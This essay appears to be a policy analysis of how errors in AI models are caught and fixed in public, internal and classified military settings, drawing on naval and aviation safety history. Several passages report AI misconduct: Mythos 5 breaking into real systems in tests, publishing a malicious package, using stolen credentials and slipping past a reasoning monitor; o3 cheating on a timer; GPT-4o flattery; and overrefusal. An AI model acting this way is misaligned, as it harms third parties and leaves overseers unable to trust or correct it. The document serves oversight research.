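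California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and a government agency is a third party. On that wording alone, supplying a new frontier model to an intelligence service would require a public report, while using the same model inside the company would require only a confidential summary of the risks. Kwon and Casper also point out that the summaries come without the underlying test data, and that neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers some of its duties. Developers have 15 days to report an incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, but they can report only the incidents they know about.

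The row on retraining may change. According to Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon has been planning secure facilities where companies would train versions of their models on classified data. Models can repeat parts of their training data, so the government would be very unlikely to give uncleared researchers access to these versions. Such a model would be much closer to the internal models that Stix and colleagues describe, because it would have no public counterpart trained on the same material. Pistillo and colleagues mention reports that some of the Pentagon's data has already been used for fine-tuning, a late stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

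### One mistranslation in three settings

Suppose a man says on the telephone, in a dialect with few written texts, that his group will not move its trucks tonight. A model misses the negative and produces a fluent English translation in which the group will move them.

In the public setting, someone has leaked the recording and a reporter has run it through a commercial chatbot. After the story is published, some speakers of the dialect will listen to the original and notice the mistake. They complain to the newspaper and on social media, where the developer's staff can see the complaints. The developer runs the recording again, finds that the model handles this kind of negative badly, and adds examples to the next version's training data. Any speaker of the dialect can then retest the sentence, and a linguist can test five hundred others. The repair is the step most likely to stall, because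 a small dialect brings in little money and the developer may leave the fault alone for years. Even then, reporters know not to trust the model with that dialect.

Now suppose the developer's own security team finds the recording while tracking a gang that wants to steal the company's model weights, and uses an unreleased model to translate it. Only the team reads the translation, and perhaps nobody in the company speaks the dialect, so the error may go unnoticed. If somebody does catch it, they can tell the people who train the model, who have the full record and the training data and could have a better version running within days or weeks. Nobody outside the company checks the repair or learns that one was needed. Still, the company will probably release this model or a close relative eventually, which would give the public a chance to find the fault.

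On a classified network, the recording is an intercept. A cleared linguist could notice the error, but the agency is using a model because it has too few linguists, and nobody has a reason to send them a call whose translation reads fluently. Later events may not expose the error either, because if the trucks stay where they are, the analyst may conclude that the group changed its plans.

If a linguist catches the error, she can tell her supervisor and the contractor who maintains the installation, but she can't send the recording to engineers who lack clearances. She could invent a harmless sentence with the same grammar and ask permission to send that. If the public model also gets the sentence wrong, the developer can find the cause as easily as in the first case. If only the government version gets it wrong, somebody with a clearance has to do the work on the agency's premises or on a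 copy elsewhere. The repaired model then needs security approval, and the old copy stays in use until then. Colleagues in her office can test the new one, but another office, in a separate compartment, may be using the same model for the same dialect and never hear about the error or the repair.

Internal use is therefore weak mainly at noticing errors and checking repairs, while classified use can fail at every step. If a fault exists only in a government version, public users can't catch it later.

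### How developers disclosed their own test incidents

Internal use was less closed by the end of 2026 than it had been when Stix and colleagues wrote, partly because of security incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Another developer's disclosure had led Anthropic to check. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

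The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a set-up error had left one open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

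In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, given single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. Audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

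Anthropic was investigating itself and chose what to release. But it corrected its earlier, more favorable account and published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could challenge its analysis. Involving outsiders also helped before they had examined anything. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, which it discovered after staff assembling records for METR found transcripts the search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

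Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also publicly reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

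Earlier in 2026, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which parts of that information METR could disclose.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement on 15 October that goes considerably further. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions in a few categories it set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks.

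The first results show how much a developer can withhold under a redaction clause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked why. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She said that the material could help other AI developers and that the committee could not have it either. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

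OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the people in control of them, including during internal use.

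*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and may read their raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

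Transluce itself writes that the pilot's access is "not comparable" to the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI ran the pilot without being forced to and thought it chose good assessors, but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

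So the developer still controls much of what the public learns. But the objection that nobody outside ever examines internal use no longer holds for these two companies. Outside reviewers can now see some of it, and they have a right to say publicly when a company's restrictions have affected their conclusions.

### Whether classified use has anything comparable

The nearest public equivalent is a clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* that provides for OpenAI engineers with clearances to help the government on site, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". This could be quite useful. In the truck example, the linguist could play the recording to someone who understands how the model works. These researchers can help report, diagnose and fix problems, but they add little independent checking because they work for the supplier and their clearances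 require them to keep classified material secret.

By early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor an AI company had announced an arrangement for independent evaluators to examine a model in use on a classified network and publish their findings. The evaluators inside the companies are only a partial substitute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether monitors cover every place where staff use it. An evaluator at Anthropic's offices can study the company's procedures, but an agency has its own. Anthropic can also redact customer data, so if METR did find a failure at an agency, it probably could not publish the details.

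Embedding evaluators on classified networks would require more than giving them desks and clearances. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on their findings. Publication would be difficult for an agency, though perhaps not impossible. METR's public report was heavily redacted, but it still included METR's conclusions and disclosed that important evidence was missing. An evaluator on a secret network could publish a similar statement without describing any intercepts.

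### Users who do not work for the developer

Classified users are independent of the developer, an advantage that the comparison with internal use leaves out. Anthropic says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Many employees of AI companies do hold equity, and reporting a serious fault may delay the launch of a product that their colleagues have worked on for a year. An intelligence analyst normally has no such stake. If the model wastes her time, she will complain, and her agency has the money and standing to make a supplier listen, as it did when Claude refused to handle classified documents.

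An agency's independence from its supplier is a real advantage, and neither Stix and colleagues nor Kwon and Casper had reason to consider it. But it doesn't make the agency neutral about its own programme. An official who has promised superiors a faster intelligence service has something to lose from bad news about the model. The Pentagon's January strategy, which CNAS quotes, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An analyst who reports a vague suspicion about a model's behaviour is asking her superiors to take seriously the risk that the strategy ranks lower, and she has little evidence to show them.

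Users also can't report problems they don't notice, even if they have a reason to complain. Mythos 5's reasoning in the PyPI incident at first misled Anthropic's own staff. One of their new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, also failed to flag it when they later tested the monitor on the incident. The staff found the problem by experimenting on the model and examining its internal activity. An analyst with a deadline can't do that, but an agency could if it kept complete records, had the right to experiment on its copy of the model, and employed people who knew how.

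## The view that closed institutions can correct their own errors

Some closed institutions investigate their own equipment thoroughly. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident, and it keeps most of the details secret. Military flying is far safer than it was in the 1950s, although the public never sees the most candid crash reports. If armed forces can learn about reactors and aircraft in private, perhaps they can do the same with AI models.

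The Pentagon mostly defends its AI programme on other grounds, above all that waiting is dangerous.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The fullest statement of its case is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. Most readers of a memo about AI will think of misaligned models, and on that reading Hegseth accepts some misalignment in order to move faster. He could conceivably mean agreement among offices, since the sentence comes between remarks about adoption rates and deployment speed.

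An army that delays using AI models also makes mistakes. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. If nobody would otherwise read an intercept, a model that misreads one in fifty is probably an improvement, as long as people treat its output with suitable doubt. The harm from unread files is as hard to see as the harm from bad summaries, and an agency that counts only the bad summaries will adopt models too slowly.

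The strategy sets a target of 30 days from a model's public release to its deployment in the department, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Even if a developer met the target, the public could use the model for up to a month first. That is long enough for users to find something as blatant as GPT-4o's flattery, which took them two days, but too short for most academic studies. The target looks ambitious so far, given how long ChatGPT took to reach even the unclassified GenAI.mil.

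Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any such requirement not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner. But they argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because soldiers will stop using a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and said nothing about their progress. The strategy is meant to produce rapid cycles in which failure speeds up learning, but outsiders can't yet tell whether any have taken place.

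### Several developers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says he has wanted several AI suppliers since January 2026. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Michael took it as a warning that a refusal or an outage might leave soldiers exposed in the next operation. He also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to mislead the military.

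By May he was promising that the department would never again depend on one model. He explained in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, so he could not simply have switched on a replacement. In September he told Vincent and other reporters that any single supplier might fall behind its rivals, a reason for using several that had nothing to do with Anthropic's conduct.

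Using several suppliers is a good way to address all of these worries. If one company withdraws or its model refuses an order, staff can switch to another supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model in use without government approval.

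But the supply of models does not determine how accurate their answers are. If two models each mistranslated one sentence in fifty and their errors were unrelated, both would get the same sentence wrong only about once in 2,500 sentences, and an analyst who compared them would catch nearly every mistake. In practice their errors are related, probably because developers train on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Comparing models would still catch many errors, but somebody has to run both on the same material, and an office that uses Grok because it is fast is unlikely to wait for a second model's answer.

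### Human decisions and user reports

Officials also offer reassurance that people make the decisions. In April, Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026). But in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael describes procedures that would permit different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. His examples are a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and a missile defence system with 90 seconds to respond, where the human operator might not be able to make out the target. Many people would accept these defensive uses, but they mean that a human decision is not a safeguard everywhere.

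Even when a human makes the decision, that person can catch only the errors they can see. According to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, which Task & Purpose confirmed, the military used AI in striking 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is about one every three minutes, although many officers share the work. Michael has also said, as DefenseScoop reported, that AI could let an analyst who now reviews 1,000 satellite images review a million. In practice, the analyst would look only at the few hundred images the software selected, so she could reject false alarms but would not see an image in which the software had missed a missile launcher.

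The last part of the Pentagon's case concerns feedback from users. Hegseth wants to put AI into operators' hands and gather their comments "within days not years". This is sensible, and on a closed network it may be the most useful thing the department could do. But he also orders that funding depend largely on how much a system is used and how it affects missions. Use is much easier to measure than effect on missions. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o began when it gave weight to the answers users liked, and a funding rule based on use could also favour models that please users.

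In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael also argues on constitutional grounds that a company shouldn't impose limits beyond those that Congress has passed. His argument is about who may set the rules for a model, and it doesn't show that anyone will notice when the model gets something wrong.

### Why aircraft carriers have so few accidents

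Better support for the Pentagon comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. In the 1980s, the group began studying dangerous organisations with good safety records. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that such organisations would eventually fail spectacularly. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, wanted to know why some of them almost never had such failures.

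An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of its crew are barely out of school. Rochlin and colleagues point out that no one on board or ashore can know every task involved. The crew relies on overlapping checks instead. The cables that stop a landing jet must be set for its weight, and several people confirm the setting by voice. A landing officer watches the approach and can send the pilot round again. Others listen to the radio traffic and speak up if something sounds wrong.

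Rank matters less than a visitor would expect. Rochlin and colleagues had imagined a ship run on orders and salutes, and were surprised by how flexibly its crew worked. A 2003 summary for anaesthetists in the newsletter of APSF, a patient safety foundation, describes how decisions in such organisations move down to the lowest level that can carry them out. Later writers in this tradition often describe a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors honoured him at a ceremony.

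The carrier's crew notice, report and correct errors among themselves, often within seconds, without help from journalists or academic testers. The carrier is therefore a counterexample to any claim that correction requires publicity.

The aircraft carrier is a less useful model for intelligence work. A carrier's crew find out almost at once whether a landing went well, and they are the ones hurt if it doesn't. They also repeat the same operation thousands of times. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not show that badly run ones lacked the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later volume that Roberts co-edited, concedes that the original studies covered units such as flight operations that may not be typical of the organisations around them. The Navy also lost many aircraft while learning these habits, including 776 in 1954 alone.

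### The Navy's reactor programme

Reactors are a closer comparison to AI, because a reactor can deteriorate for years before anyone sees damage. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme from its start in the late 1940s until 1982. He demanded reports of small faults as well as large ones, and kept his own representatives at shipyards, who wrote to him without going through the local commander.

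The programme's office, Naval Reactors, still controls the plants' design, crew training and operating rules. Its director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. A captain who wants to leave port on time can't overrule the director on reactor safety. When something goes wrong, the crew work out what happened and report it, and the office passes the lesson to other ships with the same equipment.

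Separate examiners regularly come aboard to watch the crew run drills and to read the logs. These inspections proved their value in 2007, when one found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped daily checks on the chemistry of the reactor's water and forged the records, although nothing had broken. The Navy removed the captain and punished several sailors. The Navy's nuclear programme relies more on making faults hard to hide than on promising immunity to people who admit them.

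Naval Reactors also has some outside reviewers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, reviews the Navy's new reactor designs, although its advice isn't binding. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigation board cited Naval Reactors as an example for NASA, partly because its managers sought out bad news and minority opinions.

The Navy's response to the loss of the submarine *Thresher* shows that an institution can correct serious errors without publishing its findings. *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard, probably after a pipe burst and the reactor shut down. Within months the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof of the quality of every part that keeps the sea out. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost only one since, *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE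 had not certified. Most of the records of the *Thresher* inquiry stayed secret until 2020, when the Navy began to release them after a retired submarine captain sued. Submarines became safer without the public seeing those records, but the sinking itself was public knowledge, and the Navy could not have ignored it.

### Two investigations of every serious crash

Military aviation handles the fear of punishment differently. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. One is by a safety board, which looks for the cause in order to prevent another crash. Engineers from the manufacturer often help to examine the wreckage. The board's members may promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force is not allowed to use statements made under that promise to discipline anyone or to defend itself in court. A pilot can therefore admit that he was tired or had ignored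 a warning light.

A second board, with different members, gathers its own testimony and writes a report for the public and the families. Lawyers and commanders can use that report but not the confidential part of the first one. *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984) began when a pilot injured while ejecting sued the makers of his equipment, who then asked the Air Force for the confidential statements to defend themselves. The Supreme Court let the Air Force refuse, because witnesses who expected their words to reach a courtroom might say less.

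Secrecy can help people report errors. An analyst who has passed on a false summary might admit it more readily to a confidential safety office than to her supervisor or a newspaper.

The system still sometimes needs outside pressure. In 2001 the Marine Corps relieved the commander of its squadron of Osprey aircraft after an anonymous insider sent the Pentagon and CBS a tape of him telling mechanics to lie about how many of the planes were fit to fly. The Osprey's future was in doubt, so the squadron had a strong motive to report good news. Later, when military crashes seemed to be rising, Congress set up a commission, which counted 6,079 mishaps and 198 deaths between 2013 and 2018. In 2020 it recommended, among other things, a joint safety council, because the services collected data in ways that made comparison difficult.

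### Sagan's nuclear near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the Berkeley group's optimistic view against a rival theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave no time to intervene. Sagan chose to study American nuclear weapons because no bomb had ever gone off by accident, which should have favored the optimists. He found a long series of close calls in declassified records.

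One false alarm occurred on the morning of 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. The air defence command had hastily turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba. Shortly before nine o'clock, its operators reported a missile heading for the area of Tampa, Florida. The command passed the warning to the headquarters of the nuclear bombers, and officers waited for an explosion, which didn't come. Someone at Moorestown had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba just as a satellite rose over the horizon, and the operators took the combination for a real missile.

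On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at the air defence command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers took about six minutes to establish that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and fighters had taken off by then. The obvious lesson was to keep exercise data well away from live warnings.

This time the story reached the press within days. After two more false alarms in June 1980, which investigators traced to a faulty computer chip, the Senate examined the problem and the command moved its software testing to a separate site. Publicity may have helped, since the earlier error was kept secret and recurred, but this can't be proved because computers had changed greatly since 1962.

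Sagan's other major case is a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that the Air Force kept circling over Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s as a safeguard. Thule had a radar that would give early warning of a Soviet attack. If the radar went silent, the crew could look down and report whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had merely failed.

On 21 January 1968 a crew member on one of these flights put foam cushions near a heating vent, and they caught fire. Six of the seven men survived by ejecting. The aircraft crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives inside the bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The planners had added the bomber to prevent a mistaken war, and they seem not to have foreseen that it could help start one. If a bomb had exploded with a nuclear yield, headquarters would have lost contact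 with both the radar and the bomber, and the sensors at Thule would have reported a nuclear blast, which were exactly the signs it expected from a surprise attack.

The Thule case is a warning about redundancy in general, including the Pentagon's use of several AI suppliers, because backups provide much less protection when one event can disable or mislead all of them. Sagan added in 2004 that people may take less care when they know somebody else is checking, and may take bigger risks because they feel protected.

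He gives several reasons why the nuclear forces learned so little from such events. It was often unclear whether an incident showed that the system was dangerous or that its safeguards worked. Commands had budgets and reputations to defend, and junior officers had careers to protect, so reports tended to leave out the worst parts. Secrecy then kept these reports from others who could have used them.

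Secrecy also kept information about accidents from the people who made the weapons. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory who were startled to learn how many accidents their products had been in. An AI developer is in a similar position when its model runs on a network it can't see. Even Sagan's research had gaps. *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, says that Schlosser obtained 245 pages of incidents through a freedom of information request, and reports finding no mention in Sagan's book of the incident then in the news.

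### The high-reliability school's reply

La Porte replied in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described how certain organisations achieved remarkable results day after day, and left open whether those results would last or whether others could copy them. In a separate reply to Perrow, he and Rochlin argued that the two schools were asking different questions, one about why accidents happen and the other about how people usually avoid them.

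This point is fair but limited, and defenders of the nuclear forces can add that the outcome supports them. In 1962 and again in 1979, officers checked the alarm against other evidence and did not retaliate, as one would hope in a highly reliable organisation. Perrow would call much of that luck. A record of no accidental nuclear explosions can't settle the matter, because a very safe system could produce it, and so could a moderately dangerous one that had been lucky for a few decades.

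But the reply doesn't rebut most of Sagan's evidence about learning, since an organisation that is good at catching errors as they happen can still forget them afterwards. The two sides also disagree less about secrecy than they seem to. In 1996 La Porte himself listed outside watchers, meaning regulators and other groups with enough access to notice when standards slip, among the things that keep such organisations reliable. So even the school most favourable to self-correction expects organisations to need some outside help.

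### Which conditions carry over to failures without wreckage

These cases suggest nine conditions under which closed institutions have learned from error. The last column describes how each would apply to a plausible mistranslation or a misleading summary.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can miss the failure | *Thresher*; crashed aircraft | Rarely, since the text reads well |
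| People can report errors without fear | Air Force safety boards | Yes, by a change of rules |
| Investigators don't run the programme or punish its staff | Safety boards; reactor examiners | Yes, if an agency can hire people with the skills |
| A safety authority can overrule commanders | Naval Reactors | Yes in principle, but it would conflict with a 30-day target |
| Detailed records survive | Reactor logs; flight recorders | Yes, and more easily, because software can store every question and answer |
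| Lessons reach everyone with the same equipment | Notices to the fleet | Partly, since compartments get in the way |
| Operators share the danger | Carrier decks; submarines | Seldom, because a bad target list harms other people |
| The equipment changes slowly | Reactors that serve for decades | No, if a new model arrives every few months |
| Some outsiders have access | Congress; the nuclear regulator | Only as far as the government allows |

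An agency could adopt several of these measures fairly quickly. Protecting analysts who report errors and keeping full logs, for example, require no advance in AI. Independence would take more effort. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that NSPM-11 brings model testing in-house, and Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memo names no office responsible for assurance. The memo also defines "AI incident response" to cover the detection, analysis and repair of malfunctions, but the published text never uses the term again. A classified annex may do so.

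The first condition is the hardest to replace because most of the others apply only after someone knows a failure has occurred. Military aviation rules call for an investigation when someone dies or the damage exceeds a set sum. A false summary causes neither when it first appears. If it leads to a strike three weeks later, investigators may examine the aircraft, the bomb and the pilot's orders without looking at the summary.

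Institutions can sometimes find errors before they cause visible damage. Bad water can take years to damage a nuclear reactor, so crews test it every day against known limits. An intelligence office could do something similar by having a linguist retranslate a random sample of the model's work. If the model makes one serious error in every 500 translations and the linguist rechecks 20 a week, she will find an error about every six months. In that time, an office that produces 1,000 translations a week will send out about 50 with serious errors. Larger samples would find errors sooner, but they would take up more of the time the model was meant to save linguists. Also, no instrument can measure the accuracy of a summary as easily as a crew can measure the acidity of water.

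Misaligned conduct is harder to inspect for than water quality, because a model may behave differently when its input suggests a test. Random rechecks partly avoid this problem, because inspectors can choose the sample after the model has finished its work. But a recheck of the finished product can miss that the model cheated while producing it, as o3 did with METR's timer.

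## What the developer can see and change once a model is installed

An agency can recheck a model's work without help, but only the developer can retrain the model. The agency's findings will improve the model only if they reach the developer, so it matters a great deal how much the developer can learn for itself. If classified use were like internal use, the developer would at least have the records. The Pentagon warned in March 2026 that a developer might interfere with a model during a military operation.

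Outsiders relied mostly on company announcements until Anthropic sued the Pentagon and its executives described in sworn declarations how Claude runs on military systems. The government, which operates those systems, did not dispute the description.

### How the question reached two courts

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree, and said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which someone might sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel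 Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a sabotage risk. Amodei refused in public on 26 February, and the ban followed the next day.

Hegseth issued the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the statute before her was about covert sabotage, which does not include openly refusing a contract term. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

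The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

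The facts about access come from the California case, mostly from declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector. Both had an obvious interest in showing that Anthropic could not interfere with military systems. Lin calls their account undisputed, meaning that the other side did not contest it, and no independent engineer seems to have inspected the installations. But the Pentagon was best placed to prove the executives wrong and had a strong incentive to do so. Its lawyers instead wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and relied on one of the declarations themselves. The account is therefore about as reliable as public evidence on a classified system is likely to be, although it covers only one company's models, as they ran up to 2026.

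### What Anthropic could see

The public version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts or directly observe how the department uses the model. Its role in an installation ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

A developer that can see conversations can find faults that no user has reported. If people keep rephrasing the same kind of question, for example, the first answers were probably bad. Anthropic can see that pattern in the public's use of Claude, but it cannot notice failures on a classified network because it cannot see the conversations there.

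Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The system records the scores, but Anthropic can't read them, and the monitor can't block a request or affect the model's behaviour. An official or contractor with access to the scores could spot a suspicious pattern, but it's unclear from the California record whether anyone checks them.

The scores would probably be of limited use to Anthropic even if it could read them. They rate prompts, presumably by how likely each is to involve a harmful use. A request to translate an intercepted phone call is ordinary work, so it should get a low score even if the translation is wrong. So should a routine coding task on which the model cheats. The scores might help Anthropic discover that an official was misusing Claude, but they would rarely reveal misaligned conduct or errors that look plausible.

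That leaves reporting by the customer. According to its head of public sector, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers, apart from the argument over usage limits. Claude may well have performed impressively, and Hegseth himself praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. But public users of closely related models complain every day, so it would be remarkable if more than a year of intelligence and military work had produced no complaint about performance.

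The statement can't be complete if taken literally. Anthropic knew that its ordinary models refused too many requests about classified material, because it built Claude Gov partly to fix that. It had also heard about refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial model. Both problems stopped people from doing their work. The most likely explanation for the absence of other reports is that complaints about individual wrong answers stayed within an office or reached only the contractor, and that many wrong answers prompted no complaint. The declaration can't show how much each of these contributed.

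The two limits at the centre of the dispute were also weaker because Anthropic could not see how Claude was used. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If an office had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only from the office, a contractor or a newspaper.

### What Anthropic could change

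An installed copy of Claude does not change. It doesn't learn from the files it reads or get worse with use. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicates that Anthropic cannot introduce new data into it. Michael's memo of 2 March, the Pentagon's main written case against Anthropic, had warned that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic did so. Updating Claude requires replacing the model with a newly trained one, whereas conventional software can be patched.

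A fixed copy makes errors easier to diagnose. The linguist in the truck example could retry her sentence a month later on exactly the same model. Anthropic presumably keeps the same weights, so her harmless substitute has a good chance of producing the error on Anthropic's copy too.

A sentence alone may not be enough to reproduce a failure, because a model's behavior also depends on the contractor's instructions, the documents it has already read in that session and the tools it can use. Anthropic saw this with Mythos 5, which misjudged its targets mainly when it had the task's full history. If an agency sends Anthropic a harmless extract of a failure, Anthropic's engineers may see the model behave well and conclude that nothing needs fixing.

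Using a fixed copy does the most harm when the model needs repair. Once OpenAI had acknowledged GPT-4o's flattery, it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Anthropic cannot do this on a military network, because it cannot access, alter or shut down an installed model. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

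Suppose Anthropic discovered that a public version of Claude invented details when summarising long documents. It could withdraw that version the same day. If a classified copy had the same fault, Anthropic could only warn the Pentagon. Officials could then tell analysts to stop using Claude for long documents, which would be quicker than waiting for a new model. But they would be acting on a company's warning about an error that none of their own staff had reported, and some of their recent intelligence might already rely on invented details.

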